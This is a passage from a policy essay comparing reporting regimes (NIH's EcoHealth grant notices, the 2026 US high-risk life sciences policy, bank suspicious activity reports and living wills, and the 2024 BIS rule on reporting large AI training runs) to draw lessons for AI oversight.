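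In May 2016, NIAID staff concluded from EcoHealth's annual progress report that some of the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the experiments were highly unlikely to create anything dangerous. It also proposed that if an altered virus grew faster than an agreed benchmark, it would stop those experiments, tell NIAID at once and help decide what to do next. NIAID accepted the prediction, decided that the pause did not apply and added this safeguard to its conditions.

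NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018 under the new framework and reached the same conclusion. The terms for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if any virus showed growth more than one log (tenfold) greater than the natural strain. Further work might then need review by HHS.

The requirement was sensible. EcoHealth and NIAID both expected nothing alarming to happen, and it gave them a way to find out if they were wrong. It also relied on a measurement, so nobody had to decide during the experiment whether a result seemed worrying.

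EcoHealth's progress report for that fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. NIH's rules required staff to ask about a late report within 30 days, but they did not do so until 23 July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report 11 days later, almost two years late. It told the auditors that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019 and that NIH's system had then locked them out because the grant had been renewed. The auditors found a draft started that month, but no evidence of a complete upload or any messages about a technical problem.

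When NIH staff finally read the report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the tenfold threshold and that EcoHealth should have notified them immediately. EcoHealth disputed this on several grounds:

- It said it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it submitted on time in 2018.
- It said NIH had never set a deadline for the notice, and that the amended award did not use the words "immediately notify".
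- It said NIH had misinterpreted the experiment, which did not show the kind of growth that required a report.

NIH could not determine whether the two progress reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth could not obtain the laboratory's scientific records, and it pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the laboratory 18 months before requesting those records. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual report is not an immediate notice, and found that the 2018 award required immediate notice. The inspector general also found that NIH had never clearly explained how to give such a notice or how quickly.

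The way the two duties failed matters more here than the scientific dispute. A progress report has a due date, so NIH could have noticed in October 2019 that it was missing. A notice of an unexpected result has no due date, so if none arrives, the agency cannot tell whether nothing happened or somebody failed to report it. NIH was therefore relying on the annual report to reveal a missed notice. Even a punctual report could have arrived 16 months after a result from the start of the year it covered, and many AI training runs would be over by then.

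NIAID worked much faster when it was reviewing a proposal. On 30 April 2020, its staff noticed a possible problem in another EcoHealth application. They asked about it the next day and had an answer on 5 May. On 7 May they decided that the work did not need HHS review, but they suggested a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop and notify them if certain results occurred.

The inspector general recommended that NIH define the process and timeline for "immediate notification". NIH agreed and promised to do so within 90 days of the audit's publication. It had already required EcoHealth to submit reports and inspect its partners' laboratories every six months.

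### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 policy combined the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework, and made the scientist responsible for the first assessment of both kinds of research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended projects in June. The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months.

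The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Work that "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding after an outside review. A project's eligibility for funding can therefore depend on the size of its predicted risk.

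An application now goes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the work may qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. They add a full assessment and a safety plan if an agency is considering funding it.
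3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that the scientists missed.
4. A new national review body, made up of officials and outside experts, recommends whether to fund the potentially dangerous projects, normally within 90 days.

Scientists must also keep reassessing their work after they receive funding. If a project may have become dangerous under the policy's definition, they must halt it immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This deadline fixes the vagueness in EcoHealth's grant, but only for the most serious category. When an ordinary project becomes potentially dangerous, the scientist must halt it, analyse the risks and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline.

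Each year, the national body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which are statements that a project is not covered. The 2017 review group had no such way to find mistakes. But 25% is a maximum, so the body could comply by auditing none. If agencies considered 10,000 proposals a year and nearly all the attestations were negative, the full 25% would be about 2,500 audits.

| System | Who first identifies the work | Stage | Who reviews it | What reviewers can do |
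|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 bird flu papers | Officials who learn of the papers | Publication | NSABB | Recommend changes to the papers |
| 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies | Funding agency, later also the scientist | Proposal and during work | Institution and funding agency | Require a plan to reduce risk |
| 2017 framework | Funding agency | Before funding | HHS group | Recommend refusal or conditions |
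| 2024 policy | Scientist | Proposal and during work | Institution and funding agency, plus the department for pandemic risks | Recommend or require conditions on funding |
| 2026 policy | Scientist | Proposal and during work | Institution, funding agency and national body | Recommend against funding; the agency can refuse or withdraw it |

The new system is incomplete. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension under the executive order continues until the agencies finish both the guidance and the review system. The rules largely exclude privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report their risky private projects once a year.

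### What scientists say about burden and delay

ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, describes the new policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as a "single, clear standard" that replaces complex and subjective ones. Many scientists disagree. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

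The same report partly supports the complaint that the rules reach too far. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work involves antibodies and has no direct connection to a pathogen. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease experts also worry that limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

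The two bird flu projects that the 2014 pause stopped did not get approval to continue until 2018. A 90-day review is much shorter than that delay, and an applicant who already expects to wait months for a grant may be able to tolerate it. The policy also allows a 30-day review for emergencies and urgent national security work.

Reporting duties can also hinder a public health response. A separate federal programme requires laboratories to register and accept inspections if they hold certain listed pathogens. HHS officials told GAO that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to the list would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories during the pandemic, and the law let HHS waive the requirements for no more than 60 days. Their argument is stronger than a general complaint about paperwork because they identified who would have had to file and what work the filing would have slowed.

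### When the filer's own forecast is the trigger

A scientist usually knows more about an experiment than any official, so it makes sense to ask the scientist to predict whether it will be dangerous. It is risky to let the same prediction decide whether anyone else will check it, because an honest scientist can be wrong, and one who would lose funding by answering "yes" has a reason to answer "no" in doubtful cases. An investigator may later find it hard to prove that the prediction was unreasonable when the scientist made it.

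The penalties in the 2026 policy may make this worse. Suppose a laboratory receives $500,000 a year and has two years left on a project. If an unexpected result makes the work ineligible for funding, reporting it costs the laboratory $1 million. Hiding it risks a five-year funding ban, which would cost $2.5 million. The laboratory therefore gains financially by staying silent unless the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. If an honest report led only to a 90-day pause, costing about $125,000, that threshold would fall to 5%. Most scientists do not make decisions this way, but a regulator that wants to hear bad news early should ensure that laboratories lose much less by reporting it than by hiding it.

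An AI law that required a filing only when a company expected a dangerous capability would have the same weakness. Forecasts are more useful on a form that a company must file anyway, because an official can then question them and compare them with later results. For unexpected results during the work, the EcoHealth case supports a measured threshold, a named recipient and a deadline in hours or days. It also supports regular reports in which the filer must state that no such result has occurred, so that officials can notice a missing report and investigators have a specific statement to check.

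## Bank reports: how filing turns into routine

Scientists may lose their funding if they report a worrying result, but US banks have a reason to report too much. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. Financial businesses now file almost five million suspicious activity reports a year. The largest banks must also write plans for handling their own failure. Critics accuse both systems of box-ticking, and the evidence partly supports them.

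### Suspicious activity reports

Money laundering means moving money to hide its criminal origin or to pay for a crime. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, financial businesses must report possible signs of it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Some reports follow a fixed rule. For example, a bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000, but criminals know the threshold and split large deposits into smaller ones.

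In 1996 the government therefore added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which depends on the bank's judgement. A bank must generally file one when it suspects that transactions worth at least $5,000 involve a crime. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the government kept the word "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not plan around a definition and banks would keep learning how laundering works.

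FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025. Just over half came from banks, savings associations and credit unions, and the rest from businesses such as casinos and money transmitters.

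Banks file some SARs without reporting any suspicion. In 2025 cannabis sales were still a federal crime even in states that had legalised them, so a bank that served a licensed cannabis shop had to file SARs about it. In about 80% of cannabis filings, the bank was only acknowledging that the customer was in that business, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

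### How many reports anyone uses

Nobody knows what share of SARs is useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect a case, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. Partial figures suggest that a SAR rarely starts an investigation but often contributes to one.

In fiscal year 2025, about 20,000 SARs, or about 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects of five FBI programmes covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and organised crime, although other agencies also use the reports and some become useful years later. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service opened 11.7% of their new cases because of a filing, usually a SAR. But FinCEN held at least one filing linked to the main subject in 88.6% of new cases. An agent who already has a suspect can search for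 the name to find accounts, addresses and associates, and agencies ran 63.9 million such searches that year. A match does not prove that the filing helped, since two-thirds of the new cases also matched a routine cash report.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% of the staff who answered a survey at six federal agencies had used bank reports in their work. But while more than 85% of federal law enforcement offices could search the database of these reports directly, only 54% of state offices and 1% of local ones could, according to GAO findings cited in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

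In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, asked 19 institutions how often law enforcement had followed up on their SARs. The median was 4% of SARs. That figure understates how often investigators use SARs, because they can read one without contacting the bank.

### Why a sensible bank reports too much

Takáts's model shows how reports can lose their value even if every bank is honest. It follows a single transaction through five steps:

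1. The transaction is either laundering, with probability α, or legitimate.
2. The bank can pay a cost *m* to monitor it. Monitoring produces a high or low signal, which is correct with probability δ.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost *c*.
4. The government sees only whether a report exists, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine *F*.

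A needless report costs the bank only *c*. The customer may suffer more, but the bank does not bear that harm. One false report concerned Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. The government also cannot judge later whether a report was reasonable, because it cannot reconstruct what the bank saw.

An example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, 1% of them are laundering and its signal is correct 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of laundering after each signal is:

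- **High signal:** 90 launderers and 990 honest customers, so 90/1,080 = 8.3%.
- **Low signal:** 10 launderers and 8,910 honest customers, so 10/8,920 = 0.11%.

Ideally the bank would report only the high signals. Suppose that a report costs $50 and that the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering without the bank's help. If the bank doesn't report a low signal, its expected fine is 0.0011 × 0.05 × *F*, where *F* is the fine for unreported laundering. Once *F* exceeds about $892,000, the expected fine is more than the cost of a report, so the bank does better to report even a customer it considers almost certainly innocent.

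The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $3.60 per transaction, the bank would spend $90,000 on monitoring everything and reporting the high signals. This would avoid 4.5 fines on average, so it is worthwhile only if each fine is at least $20,000.

| Fine for an unreported launderer | Bank's best choice | Reports | Launderers per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | Do not monitor | 0 | n/a |
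| $20,000 to $892,000 | Report high signals | 1,080 | 8.3 |
| Over $892,000 | Report everything | 10,000 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the chance of laundering after a report is still 1%, as it was before the bank looked. An agency with time to investigate 100 reports would find about eight launderers under the middle fine and one under the highest. Takáts shows that the highest fine leaves society worse off than no fines, because the government learns no more and the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

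He recommends lower fines and, where those are not enough, a fee for each report. Counterintuitively, he finds that the best fine falls as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder and is more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. If the government in the example uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the highest safe fine would halve to $446,000. Lawmakers who respond to a frightening new danger by raising the penalties for failing to report may therefore get less information about it.

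Real SARs include a written account of what the bank saw, which the model leaves out. A good account lets an investigator tell a strong suspicion from a weak one even if the bank files both. Computers can also search millions of reports that nobody has time to read. These two facts probably explain why investigators still value a database that should be nearly useless on the strictest reading of the model.

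### The evidence on crying wolf

Takáts tested the idea against US figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to file grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks increased steeply throughout. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

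The pattern is consistent with the model but does not prove it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed fines, reporting and investigators' priorities at the same time, and prosecutors may have charged launderers with other crimes. The prosecution data cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would exclude a case in which a SAR helped to convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime.

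*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), a later test with better data, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspectors visited. Inspections led banks to file more, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More reports therefore do not have to mean worse ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that some pressure improves reporting before too much ruins it. An inspector can examine how a bank makes its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

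US regulators slightly eased the pressure to file in October 2025, when FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they did not have to document each decision not to file a SAR. Not filing now takes less work, but regulators still penalize banks only for filing too little. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all on TD Bank.

### Living wills

Filing reports with FinCEN became routine, as one might expect with about 335,000 businesses and other filers. Much the same happened with resolution plans, or living wills, although only a few dozen banks submit them.

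The plans are meant to prevent a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued large banks partly because nobody knew how to close them safely. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Its head, Hill, describes two versions of the plans in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025). Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank's parent company explains to the FDIC and the Federal Reserve how it could go through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. Under a separate FDIC rule, the bank itself describes how the FDIC could take it over and sell it. That rule covers 48 banks, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

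Some bank resolution plans run to tens of thousands of pages, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*. At two minutes a page, one official would need about 17 working weeks to read 20,000 pages.

Replies from the regulators have been slow and hard to predict. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, used to draft these plans. In a speech, Gould (2026) said the biggest banks waited until August 2014 for comments on their 2013 plans, and until February 2015 for a clarification of those comments. They filed again that July. In April 2016 the regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, based on expectations that, according to Gould, the regulators had never published. The banks wrote their next plans to fit the new guidance.

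Regulators did find weaknesses in the derivatives sections of four of the eight largest banks' 2023 plans, according to Reg Report's *‘Shortcomings’ — and a ‘deficiency’* (2024). But the pace of review has changed little. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) shows that regulators published their letters on 15 plans from October 2025 at the end of September 2026.

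### What the plans were worth in 2023

Three large US banks failed in the spring of 2023 as depositors withdrew their money. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) examined what the agency had on file.

| Bank | Date of failure | Plan under the FDIC's rule | Warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March | First plan, filed December 2022, review unfinished | 1 day |
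| Signature Bank | 12 March | None; due in June 2023 | 2 days |
| First Republic Bank | 1 May | Third plan, filed December 2022, review unfinished | About 7 weeks |

An initial review took around four months, and 21 banks had filed on the same day in December. The unit that read the plans had asked for 16 more permanent staff and received approval for 11. The FDIC had also suspended the filing requirement between 2018 and 2021. Without the suspension, Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed in 2019 and received comments on at least one earlier draft.

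The plan it did file left out important information, including possible buyers for the whole bank and how much cash it would need in a crisis. The FDIC staff who manage failed banks got access to the plan on 9 March, the day before they had to take over. They told the inspector general that not knowing the plans in advance had slowed their first response at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

Gould is harsher, saying he has found no clear evidence that such plans have helped the FDIC resolve a large bank. He also cites an estimate that inefficient handling of failures has cost the FDIC $41 billion over fifteen years, and worries that planning contributed. This second argument is weak because costs began rising with the financial crisis, before any bank had filed a plan.

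First Republic's failure is the closest to a fair test of these plans. Regulators had commented on the bank's earlier plans, the right staff had access to the latest one, and they had seven weeks' warning. The FDIC sold the bank overnight without the emergency powers it had needed in March, but the sale cost the insurance fund roughly $13 billion, according to American Banker's *Dud-Frank?*. The warning would have helped even without a plan, so it is hard to say how much the plan contributed.

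The advocacy group Better Markets takes the opposite view from Gould, arguing in *The Banking Agencies Must Strengthen Resolution Planning* (2023) that the three failures would not have happened if the banks had had current, workable plans. This claims too much, since a plan for selling a failed bank does not stop depositors from leaving it. The inspector general's narrower finding, that thorough and current plans would have helped the FDIC prepare and respond, is easier to accept.

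The FDIC has since moved away from long narratives. In April 2025 it stopped requiring banks to analyse hypothetical failures, and in June 2026 it proposed removing more than half of the required contents. The proposal would keep, and in places add, facts that staff need on the night a bank fails, such as a map of its computer systems and the hour it stops processing payments. The FDIC would also stop judging whether plans are credible. Hill prefers to test what a bank can do. He argues that a list of key employees in an old plan is worth less than the ability to produce a correct list on the day the bank fails. Under a companion proposal, a bank that proves it can quickly give the FDIC its data would pay less for deposit insurance, as Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports.

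### When paperwork changes a company

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar drift in employment law. US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman 1992) describes how employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies, which showed good intentions whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and policies as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked. Gould makes a similar point about living wills, which he thinks sustain whole divisions at banks and regulators, along with their consultants and lawyers.

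Plans that firms write themselves can still work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines rules that make a firm study its own hazards and plan how to control them. It argues that such rules suit industries where firms differ widely and the government cannot easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI has both features.

Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested the idea on factories. More than a dozen US states had required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, generally without requiring them to carry out the plans. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the difference lasted only about six years. Perhaps the first plans identified most of the low-cost reductions, leaving few for later plans to find.

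Gould's complaints about living wills are some of the best evidence that they changed how banks behaved. He objects that banks reorganised their subsidiaries to satisfy regulators, and that cash and capital estimates invented for the plans became real limits on what banks could do. Whether those changes were good policy is disputed, but they show that the plans were more than a formality. Banks had a strong reason to respond, because under the Dodd-Frank Act regulators can order changes to a company that fails to fix its plan, and ultimately break it up.

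### Which failure fits AI

With perhaps a dozen frontier developers to supervise, officials could read every notice about AI training, but companies could still cry wolf within each notice by listing too many dangers. Takáts compares SARs with product warnings. A manufacturer may be sued for leaving out a warning but not for adding a needless one, so warnings multiply and customers stop reading them. If an AI company faced a large fine for omitting a danger and no penalty for listing too many, it would be wise to list every danger in every filing, and officials could not tell from the filings which model to test first.

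Living wills are the closer precedent because they show that filing can become routine even when few firms file. The banks wrote at length about hypothetical events, and the FDIC received the plans all at once, with too few people to read them. A four-month review would be even less useful for AI because the training run could end first.

AI regulators would have one advantage over the FDIC, which seldom finds out whether a living will would work because most banks never fail. An AI regulator could check a company's forecast against the finished model within months, and would soon know which companies' predictions to rely on.

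## The US quarterly reporting rule proposed in 2024

The US government's first attempt to collect reports on AI training relied on a law from the Korean War. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to become so.

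A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order also set thresholds for training computation. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Commerce could change these figures. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster (linked machines that can train a model together) also had to report its location and total computing power.

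Biden's AI executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, sent AI companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024).

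Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that BIS had long surveyed the industries that supply the armed forces, but companies had to respond only when it sent them a survey. In September 2024, BIS proposed a new, standing duty to report every quarter.

### A short email, then questions

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covered two activities. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. Reporting would have worked as follows:

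1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a covered activity or plans to start one within six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions.
3. The company answers within 30 days. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them.
4. BIS may ask for clarification, which the company must provide within seven days unless it gets an extension.
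5. Once the company has no covered activity, it confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop.

The last step would have made a company's silence easier to interpret than it was in EcoHealth's case, because a missing confirmation would have given BIS a reason to call. But the step applied only to companies that had already filed once, so a developer that never sent a first notice would not have owed any confirmations.

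The first email could be very short. The company had to identify the activity, but the rule did not ask at that stage for a forecast of what the model would be able to do, or for a safety plan. Those details would come in the answers to BIS's questions, which had to address four topics:

- **Training:** current or planned work on dual-use models, and the physical and computer security that protects it.
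- **Weights:** who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them.
- **Tests:** the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company has done in response.
- **Other risks:** anything else about safety, reliability or national security.

A company can fully answer only the questions on the first topic before a run begins. Test results come much later, and the quarterly timetable could delay reporting them further. A company that finished its tests on 20 July might not have had to report the results until 15 October, when the model could already be on sale. Reporting that late would have defeated the purpose Buchanan described.

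The two stages resemble merger review, except that BIS intended to question every company that filed, which was feasible because it expected at most 15. The larger difference is that the rule included no waiting period, so a company could keep training while it filed and answered questions. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) puts the maximum penalty at a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but the prison term would probably concern the executive responsible for the filing.

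### A run that fits between two filings

Each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second but achieves only 40% of it, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Together, the chips complete 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

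If the run starts on 1 May, it ends around 30 May. What BIS learns and when depends on the date the company decided to do the run.

| Company decides on the May run | First notice due | Answers due, if BIS sends questions the same day |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 January | 15 January | 14 February, 11 weeks before the run starts |
| Between 16 January and 15 April | 15 April | 15 May, halfway through the run |
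| On 20 April | 15 July | 14 August, 11 weeks after the run ends |

If the company had planned a run by 15 April, the run would have appeared in a notice before it began, and BIS could have telephoned the company or booked testers without waiting for the full answers. If the company had decided on the run on 20 April, the run would have ended six weeks before the first notice was due. Even the August date is optimistic, because the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

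A company is unlikely to assemble 100,000 chips for a run at 11 days' notice, but it could more easily move chips it already has between projects. In comments on the rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, noted that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know everything they will do over the next six months (MIRI, 2024).

The rule's wording could have caused another gap. BIS explained that each filing would cover the quarter just ended and the next six months, and Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, read it the same way. But the sentence that set the filing dates mentioned only activities planned for the next six months. A company that finished its training run in May might have argued in July that it had no planned activities to report.

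The duty to report clusters could have given BIS an earlier warning, because a data centre takes far longer than 29 days to build. But the rule covered only clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, and the cluster in the example has a peak of exactly that figure, so the duty would not have applied. With one more chip it would have applied, and BIS would have known that the cluster's owner could complete a reportable run in a month, but not whether anyone planned to.

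BIS also applied the threshold to the computing used in each training run, whereas the order's threshold covered all the computing used to train a model. The rule defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the order's threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but could argue that neither run exceeded the rule's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that the definition was unclear, though it wanted BIS to list activities that companies need not report.

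### How often to file

BIS asked for comments on the filing schedule, the thresholds and data storage. Commenters disagreed most about the schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports. CCIA and another trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), would have accepted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

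The business groups objected mainly to the burden, which they thought BIS had greatly underestimated. BIS had put it at 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarterly report. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand.

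BIS may well have underestimated the hours, but the cost would still be small. Its estimate of 333 hours a year for each company comes to about $194,000 at the $583 an hour that the government used for merger filings. If the true number were ten times higher, each company would pay $1.9 million a year, less than half the average cost of one second request in a merger.

Under annual filing, whether BIS got advance notice of a training run would have depended mostly on the run's start date. If companies filed once each January, with the same six-month horizon, they would not have to report a run planned for August until the following January.

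Several groups that wanted stricter oversight thought quarterly filing alone was too slow. MIRI proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided to start a large run should tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. This would remove the incentive to begin a risky run just after a filing date. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, also wanted extra reports to capture sudden breakthroughs. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for notice within a week when a model showed unexpected dangerous abilities.

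Under MIRI's amendment, BIS would have known about the run decided on 20 April by about 27 April, a few days before it started. But the company would have had 30 days to answer questions, so it could still have withheld the details until 27 May, when the run was almost over. A notice sent between filing dates therefore needs a shorter deadline for answers too. MIRI also suggested that BIS adjust the interval between reports to the typical length of a large training run, and shorten it if AI began to speed up AI research.

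SIIA and CCIA objected that BIS might collect more than it could use, which was a better objection than the hours reporting would take. SIIA warned that an overwhelming volume of data could make the information less valuable. Fifteen companies filing quarterly would send only 60 reports a year, so any overload would come from the length of the reports. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-teaming, because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result. That is a sound reason to keep the data available, but BIS would have needed specialists to interpret it, and the proposal did not say who they would be.

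### Thresholds and storage

Commenters agreed more widely that 10^26 operations could only be a temporary threshold. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, accepted computing power as an "interim and evolving" measure in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). MIRI called computing power an imperfect measure but the best available. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using it.

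BIS said the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024, so it was aimed at the next generation. But MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26 model of two years earlier with one-eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. It is therefore doubtful that 10^26 still marks the frontier.

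The industry groups also wanted everyone to count operations the same way. BIS had settled one question by specifying that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would halve its total and could report a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25, below the threshold.

Supporters and critics of the rule both objected to handling the reports by email. SIIA explained that companies often send an encrypted file in one message and its password in another, which gives little protection if a thief can read the whole inbox. It suggested a secure government website, while the Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing service. MIRI proposed separate levels of secrecy, with the strictest protection for training methods and the location of a model's weights. Test results could go to other agencies, such as the government's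 testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI).

The rule already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The business groups wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom of information requests, which BIS could have done with little effort.

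### A defence law used for AI safety

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for a pipeline in Alaska, microelectronics in weapons and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues from this history that the Act is about producing and stockpiling physical goods in a crisis. In her view, the AI order stretched it to cover speculative dangers and social harms with no direct connection to defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns against government overreach, called the rule an abuse of emergency powers and asked BIS to withdraw it.

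But the Act also has an information clause that is more helpful to the government. It lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Mehra concedes that the order could plausibly rest on this clause. The clause also seems looser than the "necessary and appropriate" wording the FTC relied on when it later lost its merger form, because it uses "or" and mentions the president's discretion.

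BIS wrote its proposal to fit the clause. It argued that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models, so the government had to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage or misuse them. This is a reasonable case for a survey of the industry but a less convincing basis for a permanent system of safety reports. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The Center for AI Policy liked the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

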